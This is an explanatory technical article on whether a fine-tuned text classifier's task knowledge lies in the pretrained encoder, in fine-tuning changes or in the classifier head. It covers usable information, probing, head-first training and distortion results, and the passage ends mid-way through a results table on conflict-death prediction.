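# Where Task Information Sits in a Fine-Tuned Language Model: Encoder, Classifier Head and the Test on a Second Dataset

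## What it means for task information to be in the encoder or in the head

A text classifier gives each text a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Since the late 2010s, people have usually built one by taking a large neural network already trained on unlabelled text (pretraining) and training it a little further on labelled examples (fine-tuning). The finished classifier has two parts. The encoder, a stack of transformer layers, turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers). The task head, a much smaller classifier on top of the encoder, turns a vector into a label.

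Task information is what the model has learned about its task. Whether it is in the encoder or in the head matters in practice, because someone with fifty tasks would want to know whether one shared encoder and fifty small heads are enough or each task needs its own encoder. Reusing the fine-tuned encoder on a second dataset mainly tests whether the learned features are general, and features can be in the encoder without being general. Finding out where they are requires experiments on the first dataset, which supplied the labels for fine-tuning. Those experiments need a more precise question than "is it in the encoder?", because that phrase covers several different claims.

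### Encoder, pooling and head

With g as the encoder and h as the head, the model's prediction for a text x is h(g(x)). Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) divide the model the same way in *Amnesic Probing*, but use different letters.

Much of the research on this question uses BERT, the encoder introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). Its pretraining hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and trains the network to predict them from the rest. It also trains the network to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with no labels from any later task. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

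Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token, called a hidden state or contextual embedding. A classifier needs a single vector for the whole text, and combining the token vectors into one is called pooling. Common choices are the mean over all tokens and the vector of the first token, which in BERT is a special marker at the start of every input. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) treats this choice as the main design variable and compares mean, weighted-mean and first-token pooling on the same network. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's first-token vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. A poor score from a head on that vector may therefore reflect the pooling, while the other token vectors hold plenty of task information.

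For two classes, the head needs only one weight for each of the 768 numbers and one constant. That makes 769 parameters, the count that Wang (2023) gives in *On Finetuning Large Language Models* while reanalysing a study that had frozen BERT. (With a separate output for each class, the head has 1,538.) The model listing in Keras' *bart backbone* documentation lists BERT-base at 109.48 million parameters, so the head accounts for roughly one in 142,000. One layer could be counted with either the encoder or the head. According to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, which describes a standard software version of the model, the first-token vector passes through an extra linear layer and a squashing function before it reaches the head. That layer has about 590,000 parameters, and counting it as part of the head makes the head 769 times as large. Since its weights come from pretraining, it belongs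 more naturally with the encoder. The task head is unrelated to attention heads, which are components inside each transformer layer.

Full fine-tuning trains the encoder and head together on the labelled data and can update every parameter. The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only a classifier on its output. A classifier used this way to measure what the hidden states contain is called a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes for this purpose and compared them to thermometers, since probes take readings at many points without changing the model.

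### Two things called "pretrained embeddings"

When people say that information was "already in the pretrained embeddings", they can mean either the input token table or the hidden states that the layers compute from it. In BERT, the table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, or about 23.4 million parameters. A token gets the same row in every sentence, while its hidden states also depend on the surrounding words. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the examples "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". The table row for "love" is identical in both. Its hidden state can differ, and must differ for a classifier to tell that "love" is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second.

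How much this matters varies by task. The same study trained the strongest classifiers it could on the hidden states of a multilingual BERT and on fastText, an older table with one fixed vector per word. For English parts of speech, the starting uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fixed vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, so the table alone removed nearly as much uncertainty as BERT. For grammatical relations, the starting uncertainty was 4.48 bits, and the two left 1.00 and 0.45, so context mattered more. A claim about "the pretrained encoder" is a claim about hidden states, after all the layers and after pooling.

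### Three places where learning can sit

Let g₀ be the pretrained encoder, before any training on the task, and g₁ the fine-tuned encoder, after full fine-tuning. The finished model's ability to do its task may come from what was already in g₀, from what fine-tuning changed between g₀ and g₁, or from the head's mapping from features to labels.

A network that has learned to predict missing words in billions of sentences may well produce different vectors for praise and complaint in film reviews, since the two lead to different words. It can learn this difference without any labels. Fine-tuning might then enlarge the difference, or build a feature that pretraining never produced, such as one that detects sarcasm. Either way, the head still has to determine which side counts as "positive" and where the boundary lies. Nothing in pretraining determines that label 1 stands for praise. If the two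 label names were swapped throughout the dataset, the same encoder would still work, and the head would only need its signs flipped.

A useful definition of where task information sits has to be based on what one can do with the encoder's output, because the weights alone don't show how the information is divided between the encoder and the head. Multiplying the encoder's output by any invertible matrix and putting the inverse into the head's weights changes both parts but leaves every prediction the same.

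### Why Shannon information cannot settle the matter

Information theory looks like the obvious tool. Mutual information, written I(Y;X), measures in bits how much knowing the text X reduces uncertainty about its label Y. One might hope to measure it at each stage of the model and see where it rises. It never rises. With the weights fixed, the encoder's output depends only on the text and the head's output depends only on the encoder's, and for any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

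I(Y; h(g(X))) ≤ I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph that may or may not show a lion. The picture contains at most one bit of information about that question, and no layer can add more.

Training on labels stores the labelling rule, or an approximation to it, in the weights. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which concerns the label of one new text. The only evidence the model receives about that label is the text itself.

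An encoder probably loses almost no information about its input, so there is little to gain from comparing encoders by how much they lose. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never maps two different sentences to the same vectors, which is a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. If it holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states, so they contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved something close to this assumption for decoder-only models, which read left to right and generate text. With probability one over the random starting weights, different texts yield different final-token vectors, and any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this property. They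 also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. Their theorem does not cover BERT-type encoders, which read in both directions, so for those the property remains an assumption.

If it holds, the Shannon measure gives the same number for the pretrained encoder, the fine-tuned encoder and an encoder with random weights, so it can't show where the task information sits. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that asking whether a representation encodes a property or the probe merely learned it is "a false dichotomy", because the two are the same in Shannon's terms. They granted that BERT may make information easier to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of ease, which they said was lacking except possibly in one recent paper.

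### Usable information

That paper was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their idea is to fix in advance who does the reading. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X. (Log loss is the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the true label.) Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest loss without seeing anything, when a predictor can only quote how common each label is. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

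I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V must contain predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. When V is restricted, the data-processing inequality fails, which is an advantage here. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds everything the plain text holds but has about zero usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information but greatly increases the usable information. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

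A network's layers can make information already in the input easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. Some of this can happen without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. Showing that training put a feature in the encoder therefore requires comparing the probe's score with that of a probe on an encoder that lacked the training in question.

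The result depends on the choice of V. For a fine-tuned classifier, the natural choice is the family that the real task head comes from, usually the linear one. The result then measures how much task information a head of that kind could get from a given encoder. Applying an invertible linear change to the encoder's output doesn't affect the result, provided V doesn't limit the size of the weights.

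### A worked example: XOR

Suppose a text has two independent binary features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

| x₁ | x₂ | product x₁x₂ | label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A linear head computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts 1 when the sum is positive. To get both middle rows right, it needs w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The outer rows give b < 0 in the same way, so no linear head can get all four right. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits the observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Some linear heads get three rows right, but minimising log loss does not lead to one of them, because the loss on the fourth row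 is too large. Log loss is lowest when both weights are zero and every text gets a probability of one half. The loss is then one bit, the same as with no input, so I_V is zero.

If the encoder also outputs the product as a third feature, a head that puts a large negative weight on it and ignores the other features classifies every row correctly, and its loss can be made as close to zero as one likes. I_V is now one bit, equal to the Shannon information, which has not changed.

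Where the task information sits depends on what kind of head is allowed. In this example, the text contained the signal from the start, because the two features determine the label. The encoder computed their product, which a linear head can use, and the head mapped a product of −1 to label 1. If V had included quadratic classifiers, the raw features would have scored a full bit and the encoder's product would have added nothing, because the head could have done the multiplication itself.

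*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments. With two binary inputs mixed at random into 64 dimensions, a linear probe scored 0.501 on an XOR-type label, which is chance, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. In two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, probes could read each input to an XOR perfectly at every layer tested, but reading the XOR itself still required a quadratic probe.

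An intermediate case is probably common in practice. Suppose the pretrained encoder does output the product, but at a hundredth of the size, as ±0.01. A linear head with unlimited weights can still recover the full bit, but real training stops after some number of steps and often penalises large weights. If no weight may exceed 10, the head's score can reach only ±0.1, and the usable information is about 0.07 bits. If fine-tuning scales the feature up to ±1, the same limited head can recover almost the whole bit, so a feature that was already present but hardly usable becomes usable.

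### Present, usable, used

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how neuroscience, philosophy and computer science talk about representations, and distinguish four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for some goal, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. In classification, the label determines which information is useful, so the remaining questions are whether that information is present, usable and used. Their example of information that is present but not usable is the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view but needs much further processing before a simple decoder could read it.

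Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that it could. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink available where it was printed. A person finding their way relies only on the information about the streets. Yetman therefore requires a representation to play a causal role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

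For a linear head, we can say exactly what information the last step uses. A two-class head with a single output uses only the component of the 768-number vector that lies along the direction defined by the head's weights. Any change to the vector at right angles to that direction leaves the prediction the same. A new classifier might find other information in the remaining 767 dimensions, but the trained head doesn't use it.

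Elazar and colleagues showed that a linear probe can find information in BERT that BERT barely uses to predict words. They trained linear probes for several grammatical properties of words. They then removed the directions those probes relied on from BERT's final hidden states, repeating until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common class, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probe accuracy for fine-grained parts of speech was only slightly higher, at 89.5%, but removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since removing as many random directions lowered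 accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy showed no significant correlation with a property's importance for word prediction.

The phrase result is limited, as the paper reporting it acknowledges, because BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. Even so, a good probe score is evidence only that the information is usable. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

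### Why the pretrained encoder and the head are not rivals

A head trained on a frozen pretrained encoder can do well only if the encoder supplies usable features and the head learns how to use them. No head of the allowed kind can beat the base rate if the encoder supplies nothing usable, as with the raw XOR features. Even with very useful features, a head that keeps its random starting weights makes arbitrary predictions. Someone who says the task information was in the encoder all along is therefore describing the same result as someone who says the head learned the task because the encoder was never trained on labels.

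The definitions turn this into simple bookkeeping. Let L be the loss of the actual head on the fine-tuned encoder. The model's whole gain over guessing from base rates is then:

H_V(Y|∅) − L = I_V(g₀(X)→Y) + [I_V(g₁(X)→Y) − I_V(g₀(X)→Y)] − [L − H_V(Y|g₁(X))]

The first term is the information already available from the pretrained encoder, the second is the change due to fine-tuning, and the last is the available information that the head fails to use. For example, suppose two labels are equally common, so guessing gives a loss of 1 bit. Suppose also that the best linear head reaches a loss of 0.40 bits on the pretrained encoder and 0.15 on the fine-tuned one, while the actual head reaches 0.20. The total gain of 0.80 bits is then 0.60 from the pretrained encoder plus 0.25 from fine-tuning, minus the 0.05 that the head missed. The head's term is never positive because the head can only use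 information that the encoder makes available. With an untrained head, the total gain would be zero or negative.

The main competition is between the first two terms, which can be hard to separate. Fine-tuning may add one useful feature while it spoils another, and the difference between the two encoders' probe scores shows only the net effect. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a finer measure. Applied here, it would train one probe on the pretrained features alone and another on the pretrained and fine-tuned features together. If the second probe does better, the improvement is usable information that fine-tuning added, even where the two encoders get the same score separately.

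## Theory: how training divides the work between encoder and head

The analysis above takes the fine-tuned encoder g₁ as given, but g₁ depends on the training run. Two runs on the same labelled data can reach the same accuracy with very different encoders. One may change the encoder's output a great deal and leave the head almost as it started, while the other does the reverse. These differences arise from the gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust each weight.

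### The two gradients

Let z be the vector that the encoder and pooling produce for a text, and let W hold the weights of a linear head, with one row per class. The head computes a score for each class, q = Wz. (Adding a constant per class changes nothing below.) The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(q_k) / Σ_j exp(q_j). If c is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss, which is the log loss of the previous section, is:

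L = −log p_c = −q_c + log Σ_j exp(q_j)

The derivative of L with respect to q_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. If y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the derivative is p − y. Because q = Wz, the chain rule gives one gradient for the head and one for the encoder's output:

∂L/∂W = (p − y)zᵀ

∂L/∂z = Wᵀ(p − y)

The second gradient then passes back through the layers to the encoder's weights. Each training step moves every weight slightly against its gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

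Both formulas contain the error p − y, but the head's gradient also depends on the features, and the encoder's gradient on the head's current weights. With two classes, the entries of p − y are always equal and opposite, so the loss can push a text's vector only along the difference between the head's two rows. What the encoder learns therefore depends on the head attached to it at the time.

### Two extreme starting points

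Suppose first that W = 0. Every class then gets the same probability, and the gradient reaching the encoder's output, Wᵀ(p − y), is zero, so the first step changes only the head. With two equally common classes and one step on the whole dataset, the first row of W becomes η(m₁ − m₂)/4, where η is the learning rate and m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the two classes. The second row is its negative. On the second step the encoder starts to receive a gradient, which pushes the two classes apart along m₁ − m₂, the direction in which the pretrained features already separate them.

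From the first training step, a randomly initialized head pushes the encoder's output in a direction unrelated to the task. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.04, so the two are almost at right angles.

When the head already fits the data, the encoder receives almost no gradient and barely moves, unless the head's weights have grown enough to compensate. This is because the gradient shrinks with the vector p − y. For a two-class head, that vector has length 0.71 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.5, and 0.014, fifty times smaller, when it gets 0.99. If the head is instead frozen at its random weights, all the learning happens in the encoder.

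A head can converge without fitting the data, and this may stall joint training later. In the XOR example, the best linear head on the two raw features has W = 0. If someone trains that head to convergence and then unfreezes the encoder, the encoder's gradient is zero for every text and the head's gradients cancel out over the dataset. Joint training would stay at this point until random variation between batches moved the weights away. A random head would have given the encoder a nonzero gradient from the first step.

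These formulas describe plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This scales up small gradients, so a small W or a small error slows the encoder less than the formulas imply.

### How long the head trains alone, and how large it is

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) study the starting points between these extremes in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*. They write each change in a text's vector as a sum over the training examples, where each term is the product of three factors. The first measures how strongly a weight change made for one example also moves another example's vector. The second is the direction, which for a linear head is Wᵀ. The third is y − p, which they call the energy. They prove that the average distance the features move is at most a constant times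 the average length of y − p when joint training starts. They describe the bound as loose, but it leads to the testable prediction that the longer the head trains alone, the less the encoder should move afterwards.

Their experiments covered image classification, image segmentation and molecular graphs. They trained the head alone for a varying number of epochs (passes through the data), then trained both parts together. Longer head-only training reduced the movement, but it improved accuracy only where the pretrained features suited the task. One image network, pretrained without labels on the large ImageNet collection, reached 77.0% on a flower dataset with no head-only training and 84.9% after 200 epochs. For a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, a small set of ten everyday categories, the same 200 epochs lowered flower accuracy from 60.7% to 44.0%. Its head had reached only 7% accuracy on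 the training data, so it gave the encoder a poor training signal. In all ten reported settings, an intermediate length chosen on validation data beat the better of no head-only training and 200 epochs by 0.1 to 3.0 points.

A larger head that has trained first can fit more of the data, which leaves less error to move the encoder. On a dataset of sketches, a linear head on the frozen encoder reached 78% training accuracy and a two-layer head reached 95%. After joint training, the squared distance between old and new features was 4.75 with the linear head and 4.21 with the two-layer head, and validation accuracy was 61.5% with the linear head and 63.8% with the two-layer head. But a very large head with random weights takes a long time to settle and sends the encoder inconsistent gradients in the meantime.

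Ren and colleagues also separated error from accuracy by softening the labels during head training, so that the head learned to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. In one pair of runs, both heads classified every training image correctly, but the softened labels left some error for the joint stage, and the squared distance moved rose from 6.7 to 9.3.

They also took the heads and encoders from seven runs of a small network trained on handwritten digits, each with a different amount of head training, and tested all 49 pairings without further training. Encoders from runs with little or no head training worked poorly with the other runs' heads, while encoders from runs with more head training were almost interchangeable. A poor score after swapping heads can therefore reflect how much head training the runs began with, even when each encoder works well with its own head.

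### Distortion outside the training data

A random head might also damage features that were good before fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved this for a simple kind of network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A very small case is enough to follow the argument.

In a simple example, the encoder turns two numbers into one feature, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies that feature by v. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the answer and the correct head is v = 1. Every training input has x₂ = 0, for example the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. Training the head alone gives v = 1, which is right for every input.

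We now train both parts together from v = 0, with squared error and very small steps. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1. b₁ and v grow together, while b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The training error is then zero, but for the input (0, 1) the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping earlier makes this output worse, because v is still below 0.79. Starting from v = 1 avoids the problem, because the error is already zero and the parameters don't change.

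The general proof covers a linear encoder, a linear head and squared error. It assumes that the pretrained features are close to ideal, that the training inputs span only some of the possible directions and that the test inputs reach outside them. Under these conditions, joint training changes the features only in the directions that the training data cover, and the head adapts to the changed features. As the pretrained features approach the ideal, the out-of-distribution error of head-only training becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On new inputs that resemble the training data, full fine-tuning does better when the features are imperfect, because no head on frozen features can then fit the data exactly. As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then both parts together.

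They tested this on ten shifts between image datasets, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. These are the average accuracies:

| Training method | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then both | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Head-only training beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators designed them to closely resemble the original data. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning still did worse when the researchers chose the stopping point using the shifted test data, scoring 61.3% against 67.1% for head-only training.

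Measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted inputs by 0.0167. The familiar inputs moved farther, as predicted, but the shifted inputs still moved 89% as far. In the linear model, inputs wholly outside the training directions would not move at all. Head-first training reduced both distances to about 0.001, which fits the claim that a better starting head protects the features but doesn't show that uneven movement caused the whole loss of accuracy.

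Later results show how much the theory's predictions depend on its assumptions. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven training methods across six training domains and found the opposite order on shifted data, with head-only training scoring lowest at 61% and full fine-tuning highest at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were weaker or the two datasets were close. According to *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), head-first training was generally ineffective for image transformers when labelled data were scarce, and often lowered performance.

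The diagnosis extends to private fine-tuning, which adds noise to the gradients to protect the training examples. Ke et al. (*Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion*) trace distortion to the mismatch between the pretrained encoder and the random head, and prove that training the head first can reduce the distortion.

### Tests on language models

Most of this evidence comes from images. Tomihari and Sato (2024) compared the same methods on text in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, using RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, and 13 classification datasets. The table covers four of them. The task in RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Amazon contains product reviews.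 The last two columns show how far the text vectors moved during joint training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, head only | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, head first | Movement, full fine-tuning | Movement, head first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 57.7% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 3.3 |
| BoolQ | 64.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 22.3 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | 73.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 21.1 | 1.8 |
| Amazon | 83.0% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 19.8 | 2.2 |

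On BoolQ, the two kinds of joint training, full fine-tuning and head-first training, ended within half a point of each other, although full fine-tuning moved the encoder's output almost ten times as far. Head-first training changed the size of the head's weights much more. Their overall size was 0.795 at the random start, 0.798 after full fine-tuning and 12.7 after head-first training. Plots for another dataset show the same pattern. Full fine-tuning sorted the text vectors by class and left the head's rows nearly where they started, while head-first training kept the structure of the pretrained vectors and moved the rows.

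The learning rate could explain some of this gap in movement. Tomihari and Sato tuned it separately for each method, and on Amazon the joint stage of head-first training used a tenth of the rate used in full fine-tuning. But on RTE, BoolQ and MRPC the two rates were equal, and the gap was just as clear.

In their explanation, how far the features move depends on the size of the head as well as the size of the error. A small change in the features z changes the scores by W times that amount, so when the head's weights are large, a small movement of the features can change a prediction. The encoder's gradient also contains W. If every weight in the head doubles while the error stays the same, one step moves the features twice as far, and that movement changes the scores four times as much. The error then disappears before the features have moved far. When the researchers rescaled the head just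 before joint training, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. The analysis treats the network as approximately linear around its starting weights and covers a single pass through the data, so it explains the start of training better than the end.

The distance moved is therefore a poor measure of how much the encoder contributed. On BoolQ, the best head on the frozen encoder reached 64.7%, and a movement of only 2.3 units raised that to 79.0%. Tomihari and Sato calculated that, at the start of joint training, the encoder accounted for about 21% of the change in the scores with a random head and 99% with a trained one, even though the trained head led to much less movement overall.

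They also trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets, where the results did not follow the pattern Kumar and colleagues found with images. Head-only training averaged about 50%, full fine-tuning 56% and head-first training 57%. If full fine-tuning distorted any features, the new features more than made up for it. Head-first training did slightly better than full fine-tuning on two of the three datasets and slightly worse on the third, but the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. These results give little support to the idea that distortion is usual in language models, though it remains one possible cause of a null result on a second dataset.

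Two newer papers cover parts of the question. *Large Decision Models* (2026) tests Qwen3.5-9B, a text-generating model, on choosing among lettered options. Training only the 26 output rows for the letters, about 106,000 parameters, recovered little of the gain from LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Validation accuracy levelled off near 72.8% across 120 settings of the head's training, so better tuning of a linear head was unlikely to close the gap. The comparison addresses how much the frozen features could supply, but doesn't test whether training the head first would have protected them. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives error bounds for a pretrained network with a new random head, a combination that earlier results did not directly cover. The bounds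 require a sufficiently wide network.

### Few labels: evidence from brain recordings

The amount of labelled data can decide whether the starting head matters. The clearest demonstration uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) compared a pretrained EEG encoder with a copy that had random weights. They trained both in the same way on five datasets and measured the benefit of pretraining as the difference between their scores. The scores are in Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

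| Training method | Benefit with 32 labels per class | Benefit with all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, new head | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| Full fine-tuning from a new head | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| Head first, then both | 0.212 | 0.166 |
| LoRA with a new head | about 0.12 | 0.181 |

With all the labels, the choice of training method made little difference. With 32 recordings per class, training a new head jointly with the encoder removed about 40% of the benefit, while training the head first preserved the benefit. LoRA trained only 2.1% as many parameters as the encoder has but lost about as much as full fine-tuning, so limiting the number of trainable weights did not protect the pretrained features.

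Full fine-tuning and head-first training both let the random copy learn features of its own, but the benefit stayed at 0.212 with head-first training. This suggests that the smaller benefit under full fine-tuning isn't simply due to the random copy improving more. The result also depends on pooling. The table uses a learned weighted average of the token vectors. With a plain average and all the labels, full fine-tuning raised the benefit from 0.122 to 0.200. The fine-tuning comparison covers only one encoder, and a text encoder might behave differently, but the finding is a reason to repeat any test of where task information sits with both few and many labels.

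### What a claim about location depends on

Of the terms introduced earlier, only the usable information in the pretrained encoder doesn't depend on how fine-tuning proceeds. It is fixed for a given dataset, pooling rule and family of heads, although estimating it well still requires training the new head well. The change from g₀ to g₁ depends on the particular run. Setting the encoder's learning rate to zero trains only the head, and setting the head's rate to zero trains only the encoder. Ordinary recipes train both, and many use a higher rate for the head.

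On BoolQ, training with a frozen encoder scored 64.7%, and both full fine-tuning and head-first training needed changes in the encoder to reach about 79%. Judging only by which part changed would place the learning mostly in the head after head-first training, and so miss the encoder's contribution. The recipe can affect how large the encoder's changes are and whether they preserve its usefulness on other data. A claim that fine-tuning put task information in the encoder therefore holds for a given learning rate, head initialisation and amount of labelled data. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues kept their encoders frozen in most of their experiments for a related reason, because an encoder updated on labels has features that mix information from pretraining and from the labels.

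## Evidence from new classifiers trained on frozen encoders

The simplest way to compare the pretrained encoder with the fine-tuned one is to remove the trained head and fit a new probe to each encoder's output. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) freezes its encoders, as Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did, to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Fitting the probes is also quick. For an encoder with 250 million parameters, all the probes for GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, can be fitted in less than five minutes on one processor.

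### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder and switch it to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which deletes activations at random during training, so that a text always gets the same vectors.
2. Run each text through the encoder once and save the hidden states of a chosen layer. The last layer is what the task head received. Earlier layers show where in the stack a feature becomes usable.
3. Pool the token vectors into one vector per text, with the same rule for both encoders.
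4. Train the probe on the saved vectors and their labels, and use a validation set to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.
5. Score the probe on texts that neither the probe nor the encoder has trained on.

The probe is usually logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear task head. Another option is ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², where X has one row per text, Y holds the labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It has an exact solution, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, so there is no risk of stopping the probe's training too early.

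### Three scores and the gaps between them

Let s₀ be the probe's score on the pretrained encoder, s₁ its score on the fine-tuned encoder, and s the score of the full model with its original head. All three are measured on the same test texts from the first dataset.

The gap s₁ − s₀ estimates the net change in usable information from fine-tuning.

The gap s − s₁ between the original head and a new head (the probe) trained on the same features should be small. If the original head does much better, the probe probably had too few training examples, was poorly trained, or used a different layer or pooling rule from the original head. If the probe does better, the original head did not use all the usable information in the features.

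Many papers report only s − s₀, because it doesn't require a probe on the fine-tuned encoder. This gap can mislead because it is the sum of the other two, s₁ − s₀ and s − s₁. If s₀ = 80%, s₁ = 90% and s = 91%, the encoder accounts for ten of the eleven points. If s₁ is instead 81%, the total is the same, but the probe is scoring too low, because the original head is a linear classifier that reaches 91% on the same features. In that case s₀ is probably too low as well.

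### Why the probe needs fresh examples

An encoder with a hundred million parameters can partly memorise the texts it was fine-tuned on. The training log in Wang's reanalysis of a frozen BERT records a squared error of 0.477 on the training texts and 0.927 on validation texts after 5,000 steps of full fine-tuning. When only the 769-parameter final layer was trained, the errors were much closer, at 1.652 and 1.834. A layer that small can't memorise much, so most of the gap under full fine-tuning must come from the encoder.

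A fine-tuned encoder tends to separate its training texts by label more cleanly than it separates new texts. A probe trained on the encoder's training texts can succeed by using features that only mark memorised examples, and nothing in the probe's training favours features that also work on other texts. Scoring the probe on the same texts would add to the problem, because the encoder's memorisation would raise the score.

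The usual remedy is to divide the labelled data into three parts, for fine-tuning, probe training and testing. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) need fewer labels because they use cross-fitting. They split the training texts into five parts and predict each part with a classifier fitted to the other four. This works for a pretrained encoder because it has not been trained on the labels. A fine-tuned encoder has been trained on all five parts, so cross-fitting would require a separate fine-tuning run for each part, leaving out that part.

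The three-way split also gives the fine-tuned encoder more labels. If 2,000 texts go to fine-tuning and 1,000 to the probe, s₁ is based on 3,000 labels and s₀ on 1,000. A useful check is to train another probe on the pretrained encoder with all 3,000 labels. If its score matches s₁, the task needed more labels but no change to the encoder.

### A frozen encoder that looked weak

A dispute in political science shows what can go wrong when s₀ is the only score. Häffner and colleagues (2023) used the text of CrisisWatch reports to predict the logarithm of conflict deaths per country and month. Their method, which builds a dictionary of conflict-related terms, beat ConfliBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on texts about political violence. Wang pointed out that they had trained only ConfliBERT's final layer, and repeated the experiment with all the model's parameters trained. R² is the share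 of the variation in deaths that a model explains.

| Model | Squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with a random forest | 1.59 | 0.64 |
| ConfliBERT, final layer trained | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| ConfliBERT, all parameters trained | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| The same, with longer inputs | 0.87 | 0.80 |

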